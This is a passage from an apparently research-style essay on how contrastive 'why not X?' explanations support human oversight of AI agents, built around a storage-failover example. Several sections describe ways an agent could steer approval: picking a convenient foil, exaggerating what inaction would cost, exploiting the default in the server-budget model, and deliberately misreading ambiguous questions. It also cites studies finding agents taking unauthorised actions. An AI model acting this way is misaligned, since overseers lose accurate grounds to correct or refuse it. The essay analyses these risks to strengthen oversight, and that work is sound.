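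The method assumes that the system already has a description of what the user believes, though Valmeekam and colleagues say that it can start with an empty one if necessary. They built the assistant for fields such as naval and space missions, where planners have formal models of the work. An agent that maintains a company's servers may not have such a model, and its guess about what the engineer believes could be wrong.

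### Reading a foil as a preference

The agent can learn something about what the user wants even from an impossible request. RADAR-X can use the foil to revise its proposal in three ways. One is to look for the plan that keeps as much of the foil as possible, by penalizing each foil action that a plan drops. For the fire chief, this gives a plan with the small engines and the address to the press. But he may care more about the big engines and the social media post, which the plan leaves out.

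The assistant can instead show him the conflicting actions and ask him to choose between them. He would choose between small and big engines, then between the post and the address. Or it can list the largest feasible combinations, such as big engines with an address to the press, and let him pick one. Both methods took about 30 seconds on this four-action foil. They search through subsets of the foil, and four actions have 16 subsets while ten have 1,024, so long requests could take much longer.

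All three methods try to preserve the actions the user named. Applied to the storage fault, they would look for a plan that still restores a backup. They would not try to infer why the engineer likes the backup. If she likes it because it costs only $1,000, an agent that inferred this might mention running read-only, which costs the same and loses no records. RADAR-X draws its conclusions from the named actions alone.

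Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether people want to name a foil. They asked 35 students to choose a plan for a delivery problem, then showed them a different plan suggested by the system. Of the 32 who wanted an explanation, 12 asked why the system had not suggested their own plan. The other 20 asked why it had suggested its plan rather than any other, even though they also had a plan of their own to compare it with. Valmeekam and colleagues expect experts with a stake in the outcome to ask about a specific alternative more often.

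The students who asked about their own plan received one missing fact at first and could request a second. Of those who requested it, 83% accepted the system's plan, compared with 42% of those who had asked the general question and received both facts at once. Facts may be easier to absorb one at a time. However, the 83% figure comes from 12 people at most, and participants had chosen which question to ask, so the groups may have differed from the start. The system also knew facts that the students did not, so the experiment can't show whether the same dialogue would help an overseer reject a bad plan.

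### "Why not restore the backup?"

Suppose the engineer puts her question to an agent that uses these methods well. The agent adds the constraint that the plan must restore a backup, and finds that last night's backup is the best one available. It reports the differences in outage, lost records and cost. With her weights, failing over still wins by 14, and she approves.

The agent has answered truthfully, compared its proposal with the best version of her idea and given her the figures that count against it. It doesn't mention the option of running read-only while replicas repair the data, because her question limits the comparison to plans that restore a backup. If she had only ruled out failing over, the agent could have considered that option too, but she had a particular remedy in mind.

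The overseer could also ask why the agent doesn't leave the fault alone, and the answer would favour failing over by a much wider margin. She would then have tested the proposal against every alternative she knows and have reason to feel more confident in it, but she would still be about to approve the wrong option.

### Experiments in which users direct the inquiry

There is some evidence that people are better at testing an idea with their own questions than at coming up with the idea. It comes from *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), a system that answers a different kind of question by letting users search for video clips of an agent's behaviour. In its highway simulation, a user can ask for clips in which the agent's car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The system turns the query into a logical formula and searches a library of recordings for clips that satisfy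 it.

Early versions let people write queries in their own words, but these were often too ambiguous for the software. One participant in a test with the video game Frogger asked for clips in which "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log." Amitai and colleagues settled on drop-down menus, which still allow 30,000 different queries about the highway. In a study of 40 people without special training, about 90% answered correctly on four of six questions about what queries meant, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Most mistakes came from confusing the positions of cars or misunderstanding the constraints.

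In a second study, 13 graduate students examined a faulty driving agent. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then tried to crash. The students watched two clips of the fault and guessed its trigger. They then checked their guesses, eight with ASQ-IT and five with HIGHLIGHTS, which shows clips an algorithm selected as important. Amitai and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 3.

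| | Own queries (8 people) | Ready-made summaries (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after checking | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

The students who wrote queries improved, while those given ready-made summaries got worse. Three of the five in the summary group abandoned the correct answer for one that was only partly right, and they complained that they couldn't find clips to test their ideas. But four of the five had included the right trigger among their first guesses, compared with two of the eight who wrote queries. Both groups had already used their system on an easier task before making those guesses, so the summaries may have helped people guess better. With so few participants, the difference could also be due to chance.

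Overseers who pose foils have the same advantage when testing an idea they already have. But ASQ-IT can't answer "why not X?" because it retrieves only clips of what the agent has done. If the agent never restores backups, there is no clip to find, and someone has to work out what would have happened if it had.

Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which the user starts by choosing a hypothesis to examine. The system then supplies evidence for and against it, possibly in comparison with another hypothesis, and need not recommend anything. The *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) tool applies this to images of skin lesions, letting a user look at the evidence for and against each of several diagnoses instead of receiving one diagnosis with an argument for it.

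Two experiments on evaluative AI reached different results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that it made decisions more accurate than either a recommendation or an explanation on its own. People also relied less on the AI, although they were slightly more likely to ignore it when it was right. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) compared the evaluative system with no help, a recommendation, evidence shown automatically, and a recommendation with evidence, and found no significant improvement. Participants used 20 facts about each of four people to estimate the probability that the person earned more than the median income, and could earn up to £6 extra for accurate estimates.

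The disagreement may be partly due to design, because Le and colleagues showed some evidence by default, while Kornowicz's evaluative system showed it only when participants clicked a button. His participants engaged little with the evidence, despite the bonus. Le and colleagues' task also gave people less information to take in, since they sorted houses into three price bands using six features. Still, Kornowicz's result is a reason for caution about any arrangement that depends on overseers to ask.

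Neither experiment required people to think of an option, because participants already knew the three possible answers for house prices and the two for incomes. Miller's proposal also includes help with generating new hypotheses, which is the part the engineer needs, but these studies did not test it.

### What a posed foil gains and costs

The main advantage of a posed foil is that it addresses the doubt the overseer actually has. The agent doesn't have to guess what she is thinking, and it can't substitute a weaker alternative without her noticing. The answer can correct her if she is wrong about the task, as the fire chief was, and her question may reveal something the agent's search missed.

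The agent still has some influence over the foil, because it fills in whatever the overseer's question leaves out. An agent trying to get its decision approved could compare failing over with restoring last week's backup, or stop planning as soon as it found a mediocre version of her idea. Krarup and colleagues' check would confirm that such a plan works, but not that it is the best of its kind. A second planner that gains nothing from approval could look for a better version.

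Even an honest answer may not stop the overseer from approving a bad proposal. In the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, supplying their own foils did not protect participants from wrong advice. A side-by-side comparison of plans may protect the overseer better than the one-sided explanations in that experiment, because it can also show where the foil is better.

Asking questions also takes time. Krarup and colleagues had 20 volunteers use their system to understand the warehouse plan. Those who saw highlighted comparisons asked 5.1 questions and spent 24 minutes on average. Their median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the volunteers who saw the two plans without highlighting. But both groups could pose their own foils, so the study measured the value of the highlighting, and it measured satisfaction rather than the quality of decisions. An engineer with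 a failing storage system may not have 24 minutes, and one who reviews dozens of proposals a night can't question each at this length.

Comparisons also take effort to follow. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared complete descriptions of an agent's policy with descriptions of how it differed from a policy the user already knew. The complete descriptions generally worked better when they were the same length or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. Users of a contrastive description have to keep referring back to the other policy. This may be easier for an overseer who has just named a single familiar action, but it could become a burden when her foil is a long plan.

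*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compares evaluative AI with conventional explanations for people who report illegal content online. Its hypotheses are that evaluative AI makes people more accurate when the AI is wrong, and leaves them equally accurate but slower when the AI is right. For an overseer, the extra time would be worth spending on proposals where a mistake would do serious harm, if she knows enough about the alternatives to ask about the right one.

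## Unstated and misread foils

When Willie Sutton is asked in a well-known story why he robs banks, he replies, "because that's where the money is." The answer is true but has the wrong foil. *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, mentions the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's version, in which a priest asks the question. The priest presumably wants to know why Sutton doesn't earn an honest living, which the answer doesn't explain. The exchange may never have happened. O'Toole (2013), in *I rob banks because that's where the money is*, traced the line to January 1951 but notes that Sutton denied in a 1976 book that he had said it.

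Sutton could misread the question because the priest left out the foil. An overseer who asks only "why?" leaves the same gap, and the agent has to fill it. If the engineer in the storage case asks "why fail over?", she could mean any of these:

- Why fail over rather than leave the fault alone?
- Why fail over rather than restore the backup?
- Why fail over now rather than in the morning? The answer depends on how fast the fault is damaging records, which the agent's table doesn't show.

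An answer to one of these questions would mislead her if she took it as an answer to another. Suppose she has the backup in mind and the agent gives her the figure for doing nothing, 48,000 records saved. She would overestimate the backup's losses by 30,000 records and might avoid it on another night when it was the best choice.

She could also be asking about more than tonight's decision. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of work on robots, separates local questions, which concern one decision, from global questions about how the robot decides in general. In speech, she could show what she meant by stressing a word, as in "why fail over *now*?", but a typed question usually lacks that clue.

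Listeners can often spot a misreading from the answer. "Because that's where the money is" makes sense only as a comparison between banks and other places, so the priest would know at once that Sutton hadn't answered his question. The engineer may not be able to tell, because an answer such as "because it limits the loss of records" fits more than one foil.

### How people fill in the foil

In *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, Britt Besch and Tobias Gerstenberg studied how listeners choose a foil. They wrote 15 vignettes, three versions each of five short scenarios, and showed them to 200 people. In one vignette, Frank wants cooler air, and turning on the air conditioning would work better than opening a window. Sally opens the window, and someone asks why.

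About 50 people read vignettes and chose which of three possible foils the questioner meant. Three other groups of about 50 answered different questions about the same vignettes. One, which did not know how the story ended, said what could happen next. Another said which alternative was closest to what had happened, and the third said what could have happened instead. Besch and Gerstenberg then checked which group's answers best matched the foils the first group had chosen.

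| What the other group judged | Correlation with foil choices | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| What could have happened instead | .82 | 67% |
| What was closest to what happened | .62 | 37% |
| What could happen next | .58 | 33% |

The three sets of judgements overlap a good deal, but their order held up in a stricter analysis that predicted each person's choice instead of group percentages. Compared with treating the three options as equally likely, judgements of what could have happened instead predicted choices much better, judgements of closeness somewhat better, and guesses about what would happen next worse.

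Besch and Gerstenberg say this happens because learning the outcome changes which alternatives seem likely. Before Sally acts, Frank might be the one to do something about the heat. Once she has opened the window, a listener can infer that she is hot too or wants to help him, and the natural foil becomes Sally turning on the air conditioning.

The same thing would happen in the storage case. Before the alert, the engineer expected a quiet night with no repairs. When she learns of the fault and the agent's wish to fail over, she thinks of the usual repair. An agent that used her earlier expectation would answer "rather than do nothing", when she is more likely to mean "rather than restore the backup". Besch and Gerstenberg also mention work by Kominsky and Phillips suggesting that people favour alternatives that conform to a norm, which again points to the usual repair.

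The experiment has limits that matter for oversight. The questioners were fictional, so there was no correct foil, and the results show how people interpret a question rather than how often they interpret it correctly. Participants chose from three options instead of coming up with their own. Besch and Gerstenberg also told participants to assume that the questioner knew everything they knew. An agent usually can't assume that about its overseer, and the assumption would be wrong in the case of the read-only option.

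### Language models on the same task

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same vignettes to four language models, asking each question 50 times. Llama-3.1-70B's usual choice of foil matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 vignettes, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, matched in six and five. With three options per vignette, random guessing would match in five on average.

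The larger models look worse on cross-entropy, which takes account of how often they gave each answer. It measures how poorly one set of choices predicts another, so lower is better. When Besch and Gerstenberg used half of the human participants to predict the other half, the score was 0.86. Llama-3.1-70B scored 1.65 and GPT-5.2 scored 1.75. Giving all three options an equal chance would score the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10, which is better than every model in the study. The models probably scored badly because they gave nearly the same answer every time, even in vignettes where people disagreed or preferred another foil. An agent like this would often guess the right foil but give little sign of doubt when it guessed wrong.

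The models' foils also weren't reliably connected to their other judgements. When people think something could have happened instead, they tend to choose it as the foil. GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.1-70B showed a weaker version of this pattern in the group percentages, but in the stricter analysis, none of the three kinds of judgement predicted any model's choices better than chance. So a designer can't find out which foil one of these models will assume by asking it what else could have happened.

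Models released since then are stronger and may do better. Besch and Gerstenberg knew of no earlier work that compared models with people on this task, so there is no trend to extrapolate from. The nearest evidence concerns another kind of unstated meaning, the implications of sentences with "if". "If you mow the lawn, I'll pay you" suggests that you won't get paid otherwise, but "if you're hungry, there's soup" doesn't suggest that the soup depends on your hunger. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 25 models with 313 people on such sentences in four languages. People adjusted their interpretation to the context, while the models did so only partly and varied widely. Some models applied the same interpretation to every sentence.

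Besch and Gerstenberg also suggest that explainers may favour foils for which they have a coherent explanation, though their experiments did not test this. If so, an agent could use a flattering foil without trying to win approval. In the storage case, doing nothing is the easiest alternative to argue against, so the agent would tend to interpret "why fail over?" as "why fail over rather than do nothing?" Sutton's misreading was similarly convenient, because it is easier to say why banks are good targets than why robbery is acceptable.

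Some evidence suggests that models can also misread on purpose. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) cites work by Choi and others in which language models deliberately misinterpreted ambiguous statements to advance their own goals over the user's. Those ambiguities concerned words such as "some" and the grouping of logical statements, but a question without a foil leaves at least as much room for misreading.

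### Answering for every valid foil

Winikoff describes a way for an agent to avoid guessing. His agents use a goal-plan tree, a diagram that splits each goal into either steps that the agent must all carry out or options from which it picks one. The coffee-fetching agent can get coffee from the kitchen, Ann's office or a shop. If it picks the kitchen, it needs a staff card, either its own or one borrowed from a colleague.

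A valid foil is an action that the agent didn't take but could have taken in place of the fact. To check this fully, the agent would have to search through the possible sequences of actions, so Winikoff uses a simpler test. The fact and the foil must lie on different branches of the same choice, and each must be a possible first action on its branch. If the agent fetched its own card, the valid foils are getting a colleague's card, going to the office and going to the shop. Paying at the shop isn't one, because the agent would have to go there first.

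When a question names a foil, the agent leaves out reasons irrelevant to that foil. If the question doesn't name one, the agent works out the answer for each valid foil and gives the union of those answers, so it leaves out only the reasons that are irrelevant to every foil.

The complete explanation of why the agent fetched its own card has six parts:

- It wants coffee from the kitchen.
- It has its own card.
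- A staff card is available.
- Ann is not in her office.
- It prefers its own card to a colleague's.
- It prefers the kitchen to the shop.

When the foil is named as a colleague's card, the answer is only that the agent has its own card and prefers to use it. Winikoff doesn't work out the merged answer for this example, but his definitions determine it. Comparing the card with a trip to the shop involves the choice of where to get coffee as well as the choice of card, so the answer has all six parts. Ann's absence is among them because the method lists every option that was unavailable at a choice, whether or not it is the foil. The comparison with the office also gives all six parts, so the merged answer restores everything that naming the foil had removed.

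Merged answers could be shorter in other cases, but Winikoff's tests on random trees did not measure them. In those tests, once complete explanations had more than ten parts, they kept growing while the typical answer to a question with a named foil stayed about the same length. An unstated foil may therefore add the most length when the agent has a large tree, which is also when an overseer most needs a short answer.

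Some actions also have no valid foils under this test. Going to the kitchen is one, because it is a later step in a fixed sequence. The agent would need another rule to answer "why did you go to the kitchen?" It could, for example, treat this as a question about the earlier choice of where to get coffee.

The merged answer is long, but it helps oversight because it can reveal options the overseer didn't know about. Suppose the storage agent's tree includes failing over, restoring the backup and running read-only. If the engineer asked only about the backup, the answer would leave out the read-only option. But if she asks the vaguer question "why fail over?" and the agent doesn't narrow it by guessing, the agent also has to explain why it prefers failover to running read-only, so she learns that the option exists.

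### Conflicts as foils

A similar rule exists for programs that reason with arguments. These programs store arguments and a record of which attack which, and accept a conclusion if they can defend it against its attackers. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) illustrates this with a modified version of a Dutch police system that identifies dishonest web shops.

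In their example, someone has complained about a shop with a suspicious web address. Two arguments attack the conclusion that the shop is dishonest. The first is that the complainant has withdrawn the complaint, which would normally prevent an investigation. The second is that the shop has registered its address with the chamber of commerce. The system can answer the first because the police already know the owner, and the second because the registration recently ended.

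If a user asks why the shop counts as dishonest rather than as a case of a withdrawn complaint, the system gives only the reason that defeats the withdrawal. If the user names no foil, Borg and Bex treat as foils all arguments that directly attack the conclusion. The answer then includes the replies to both objections, so it is again the complete explanation. The system can't narrow the answer because it records only that arguments conflict, not which conflict the user has in mind.

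Borg and Bex say that no single rule for choosing the foil suits every application. When the decision is yes or no, as with a loan, they take the opposite answer as the foil, and *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) applies that rule to every why-question. When there are many possible answers, as with a medical diagnosis, any of the others could be the foil. The storage decision has many possible answers, but the engineer receives it as a yes-or-no request, so an agent could easily apply the yes-or-no rule by mistake.

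### When the foil was not the one people expected

Winikoff's study shows what can happen when an explanation uses the wrong foil. He presented participants with three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. They received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. He collected 161 responses and analysed 104, after removing people who failed attention checks or rated their trust inconsistently.

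People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who received full explanations did, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Neither group's trust differed significantly from that of people who received no explanation. When participants saw both kinds of explanation side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two.

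In one situation where people preferred the full explanation, a robot used a spatula to flip a pancake that was ready on one side. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." The foil was tossing the pancake in the air, so the explanation didn't mention that the first side was done. Winikoff suggests that participants did not consider tossing a likely alternative. They may have wondered why the robot flipped the pancake then rather than later, much as the engineer might wonder why the agent wants to fail over now rather than in the morning.

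The other case also looks like a misread foil, although Winikoff doesn't discuss it. The drone has agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery is low and it heads for a charging station. Most people would want to know why it isn't guiding the rescuer. The contrastive explanation is that it went to the station instead of charging its battery because it wasn't at the station yet. Like Sutton's answer, this is true but unhelpful. The explanation included its foil, so participants could see the comparison. They still preferred the full explanation, and the statistical evidence for a preference was stronger here than in any other situation.

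These results come from simple situations where the systems acted correctly, so the higher trust was appropriate. They don't show whether a well-chosen foil would help people reject a bad action.

### Guess, state, answer all or ask

Guessing the foil without mentioning it gives the shortest answer but is also the riskiest choice, because a misreading can go unnoticed. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil themselves. That works for overseers who know what they want to compare, but many will forget or will prefer a general question, as most students in the study by Valmeekam and colleagues did.

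The agent can make a guess safer by stating the foil it has assumed, for instance by starting "compared with restoring last night's backup". The engineer can then correct a wrong guess. This usually takes less of her time than a question from the agent would, because asking adds an exchange every time, while stating the foil adds one only when the guess is wrong. If the agent guesses correctly with probability *p*, stating the foil adds 1 − *p* exchanges per question on average. If *p* were 0.8, the rate at which Llama-3.1-70B matched the most common human choice, the average would be 0.2. The real figure would probably be higher, because an individual overseer may not have the most common foil in mind.

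The calculation assumes that she notices the wrong foil and objects. A busy overseer may accept a persuasive comparison with doing nothing, even though she meant to ask about the backup. Even a correct guess leaves out any option she doesn't know about, just as a predicted foil does.

An agent can avoid misreading an unstated foil by answering every reading of the question, if it keeps the answers separate. For example, failing over loses fewer records than restoring the backup but more than running read-only. A merged answer might therefore give "fewer lost records" as a reason for failing over and "more lost records" as a drawback, without saying which alternative each is compared with. Winikoff suspects that full explanations sometimes did worse than none in his study because they were long or complex, and a merged answer may be just as long.

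Saparina and Lapata trained a small language model to respond to an ambiguous request by listing up to five interpretations, with a separate answer to each. For example, in a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget could apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers. In training, if a request has three valid answers and the model gives two of them, it receives two-thirds of the full reward. If a request has only one valid answer and the model gives three answers including that one, it receives one-third. This teaches the model to list the real alternatives without adding false ones. It found more of the valid answers than the methods they compared it with.

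Saparina and Lapata tested database queries and questions about short passages, not explanations of an agent's decisions. But their format suits the storage case, which has only three alternatives to failing over. Separate comparisons would show the engineer that the read-only option is better under her weights. Saparina and Lapata suggest that a clarifying question may work better than a list when a request has more than five interpretations.

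Models may not ask such questions unless someone tells them to. In an example from *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026), a customer asks a banking chatbot to pay her rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. Instead, it empties her current account immediately, and she incurs overdraft fees. Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether four language models could identify a user's hidden goals in 500 planning problems, such as directing rovers and satellites. The models received the plan the user expected, much as an agent might know what its overseer expected.

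None of the models asked a question on its own initiative, but the prompts told them to name the goals and did little to invite questions. Without asking, Qwen3.5-27B found every hidden goal and added no false ones in 56% of the rover problems but only 15% of the satellite problems. The models did much better on some kinds of problem when Sikes and Sreedharan told them to ask questions first. The user was another language model that knew all the goals, so its answers were probably clearer than a tired engineer's would be. The study also concerned goals, not foils, but it suggests that designers should instruct the model to ask instead of leaving that decision to the model.

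The wording of the agent's question also matters. If the agent asks "compared with what?", the engineer will say "the backup", since that is the alternative she knows. If it asks whether she means compared with leaving the fault alone, restoring the backup or running read-only, she learns of the option she was missing before she reads any argument for failing over. This works only if the agent lists that option, and it may leave it out, as Li's shopping assistant left out the rival product's strength when he told it to favour the sponsor.

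## Doing nothing as the default foil

The simplest fixed rule for setting a foil is to compare every proposal with what would happen if the agent did nothing. The agent then doesn't have to guess which alternative the overseer has in mind, and it can't pick the one that makes its proposal look best. In the storage case, however, doing nothing happens to be that alternative.

The rule also suits an overseer who can only approve or refuse. She needs to know what will happen if she refuses, and she can't learn that from a comparison with some third course of action.

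Comparing an action with inaction also prompts the overseer to consider whether the agent should act at all. In the study by Krarup and colleagues, the most common question was why a plan included an action rather than leaving it out. Agents sometimes do things the user has not authorised, such as contacting the wrong person or going beyond the request. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets, and found such actions in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate was still 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal, and it was 38.8% on tasks with a built-in ambiguity. An overseer who sees only a comparison between two possible recipients of an email may not consider whether the email is needed.

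### Four meanings of "nothing"

The rule only works if the agent and the overseer agree on what doing nothing means. In the storage case, it could mean any of these:

- The agent doesn't fail over, but is free to do something else. By its own ranking, it would run the service read-only.
- Things stay exactly as they are. This can't happen while the fault is active, but a report that lists changes from the present state makes this comparison.
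- The agent takes no action from now on, and neither does anyone else.
- The engineer refuses, and people deal with the fault. Suppose she has to wait an hour for a colleague, who then restores last night's backup. The outage lasts 3 hours, and the company loses 22,000 records and spends $1,000.

The table counts losses from the moment of the proposal and uses the overseer's weights, which give failing over a total of 27.

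| Meaning of "nothing" | What follows | Overseer's total | Advantage of failing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not this action | The agent runs the service read-only | 16 | −11 |
| Things stay as they are | No further losses | 0 | −27 |
| No action by anyone | The fault runs its course | 150 | 123 |
| The engineer refuses | A colleague restores the backup after an hour | 53 | 26 |

The engineer would approve in the last two cases, but the difference between 123 and 26 could still matter. If failing over cost $45,000 instead of $15,000, it would beat total inaction by 93 points but be 4 points worse than refusing and waiting for the colleague.

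An explanation can use the first meaning while sounding as if it uses the third. The program in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* schedules hospital nurses and explains what would have gone wrong if it had not made a particular assignment. When a user asks why Zelda has February 3 off, the program forbids that assignment and makes the best schedule it can. The new schedule breaks a rule that Zelda's first day off must be a Saturday, so the program gives that rule as the reason. The foil is another complete schedule, much like a runner-up foil.

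The replacement schedule may not be the best one. When the user asks why another nurse, Howard, isn't on the day shift, the search could run indefinitely, so the program stops after five seconds and uses the latest schedule it has found. According to its explanation, "all possible schedules" would violate its policies, but an unfinished search can't establish that. According to an added note, other schedules might violate different policies. Of 12 people surveyed, five wanted more information than this explanation gave.

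### Baselines in research on side effects

Researchers who want agents to avoid side effects have had to define doing nothing more precisely. A side effect is a change that the task doesn't require, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

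*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *β* · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

The first term is the reward for taking action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ. The second is a penalty that grows with the distance *d* between the resulting state, *s*ₜ₊₁, and a baseline state, *s*′ₜ₊₁. The number *β* sets how much the penalty counts. The baseline plays the same part here as the foil does in an explanation, and the researchers compared three candidates:

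- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced this baseline.

The starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt, moving towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. In their simulations, agents did this under two of the three measures of distance. A storage report makes the same mistake if it attributes every record lost since the fault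 began to failing over.

The inaction baseline avoids that problem but creates another. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so the agent is penalized for an intact vase as a departure from the baseline. Once the agent has its reward, it can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break.

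This baseline also becomes less relevant as time passes. If the storage agent had done nothing for the past two years, the company might have bought different equipment or hired more staff. That comparison could help a manager decide whether the agent was worth having, but it would do little to help the engineer understand what happened tonight. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) points out that undoing old changes can cause severe harm, because people may have since made decisions that depend on them.

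Stepwise inaction is closer to what an overseer needs because it concerns only the next action, but it is misleading when stopping is dangerous. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. An explanation that compared each turn of the wheel with letting go would make almost any driving look good.

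Starting the period of inaction earlier doesn't always help. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent may take over a moving car from a human driver, so the car would crash under the inaction baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline, but say such a baseline is hard to define for tasks in general. It is easier to define for a single task. In the ship study, for example, one of the foils is keeping to the original route rather than leaving the ship without control.

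Experts have not settled on one baseline. In the 2018 simulations, stepwise inaction avoided both the sushi and the vase problems. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues recommended measuring against inaction from the start in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), because the stepwise version can miss delayed effects. Lindner and colleagues found both baselines unsatisfactory and called for a new one.

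### How the agent can affect the default

In the example behind the 2020 recommendation, an agent opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Stepwise inaction penalizes the agent for opening the door, whether or not the agent later closes it. Once the door is open, the baseline of doing nothing includes a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

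An overseer who approves actions one at a time could face the same problem. Suppose the storage agent takes the main system offline for a check and then asks to fail over. Doing nothing now means leaving the service down, so failing over looks essential, even though the agent's check caused the outage. To notice this, the engineer also needs to know what would have happened if the agent had not started. A fixed rule prevents the agent from choosing its foil, but the agent's earlier actions can still make that foil worse.

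The result also depends on the period the comparison covers. Naiff and Goel warn that it must be long enough to include delayed effects. If the storage fault does its damage at a steady rate, leaving it alone for the first hour causes one hour of outage and loses 5,000 records, which totals 15 on the engineer's weights. Failing over totals 27, so it is 12 points worse over that hour but 123 points better over the full ten hours.

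Whatever the period, the agent has to predict what would happen if nothing were done. If the engineer approves the action, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right, so an agent could exaggerate the danger undetected. If she refuses, someone can compare the prediction with what actually happens. A company could keep a record of these cases to see whether the agent's predictions are regularly too pessimistic.

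The prediction should include what people would do. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue that the baseline need not be safe, because the agent doesn't cause the bad outcomes that would happen anyway. This makes sense when the aim is to penalise the agent only for damage it causes. But the engineer wants the best result for the company, whoever achieves it. Turner and colleagues intended stepwise inaction to account for how people nearby would respond, so a no-action foil can include the colleague restoring the backup, provided he is in the agent's model.

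### Why a bad default helps the proposer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, present a simple model of how the default affects what a proposer can get. An official, called the agenda setter, proposes a policy, such as a budget, that voters can only accept or reject. If the voters reject it, a default policy takes effect.

Suppose an agent asks for computing servers and its overseer can only say yes or no. She thinks 50 servers would be ideal, and considers ten too many as bad as ten too few. If refusing leaves the agent with 20 servers, she is 30 below her ideal, so she will accept any proposal up to 80. If refusing leaves it with 40, she will accept only up to 60. In general, with an ideal of *m* and a lower default of *d*, she accepts proposals up to

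2*m* − *d*

An agent that wants as many servers as possible can therefore get one more for each server the default drops. With a default of 20, it can ask for 80 and leave the overseer no better off than if she had refused. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) calls the default the reversion point and extends the analysis to officials who want the largest possible budget, including when they are unsure how many people will vote or can hold several elections.

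So far, the overseer has correct information and picks the better of her two options. She does badly because she can't choose 50. The right to make a counter-proposal would help her, but a clearer account of the default wouldn't.

If the agent makes the default sound worse than it is, the overseer may do worse by accepting its request than by refusing. Suppose she wants the agent to have 50 servers, and refusing would leave it with 40. The agent says refusing would leave it with 20, and asks for 75. She accepts because 75 is closer to 50 than 20 is. The agent ends up with 25 more servers than she wanted, when refusing would have left it only 10 short.

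The storage agent does much the same if it compares its proposal with total inaction when a colleague could restore the backup. The engineer would then approve any proposal with a total below 150 on her weights, even though refusing would lead to a total of 53. She would approve a proposal with a total of 100, for example, which would leave her much worse off than waiting for the colleague.

When the overseer is a group, a good default can fail to protect it against repeated proposals. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, model a setter who makes a series of proposals, each against whatever policy the earlier votes have left in place. The setter gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial default, even when the voters are sophisticated. This result requires a condition on the voters' and setter's preferences that holds in many settings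 with a rich choice of policies, such as dividing up money. An agent that reports to a committee might win each vote with a different majority. A single overseer with stable preferences is better protected because she can refuse every change that would leave her worse off.

### Status quo bias

People also tend to prefer whatever is already in place, which makes them harder to persuade than the agenda-setter model assumes. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed this in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). One of their questions asked people how they would invest an inheritance. Some saw a neutral list of investments, while others read that much of the money was already in one of them. People were more likely to choose an investment when it was described as the existing one. The paper also found signs of the bias in university staff's choices of health plans and retirement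 schemes.

In *Revisiting status quo bias* (2021), Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the original scenarios and found strong support for the bias in three, including the inheritance question, but not in the fourth, a choice of car colour. Neither study involved people approving an AI agent's actions, so the size of the effect in oversight is uncertain.

In the server example, suppose the bias makes the overseer refuse any proposal that isn't at least ten servers closer to her ideal than the default is. With a default of 20, she now accepts proposals up to 70 instead of 80, so the agent gets fewer servers. With a default of 40, she accepts only a proposal of exactly 50. She would turn down 55, even though it is better for her than 40. Status quo bias protects her from some bad proposals but also makes her reject some good ones. It offers little protection when the default is terrible, because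 even a poor proposal can then be much better than the default.

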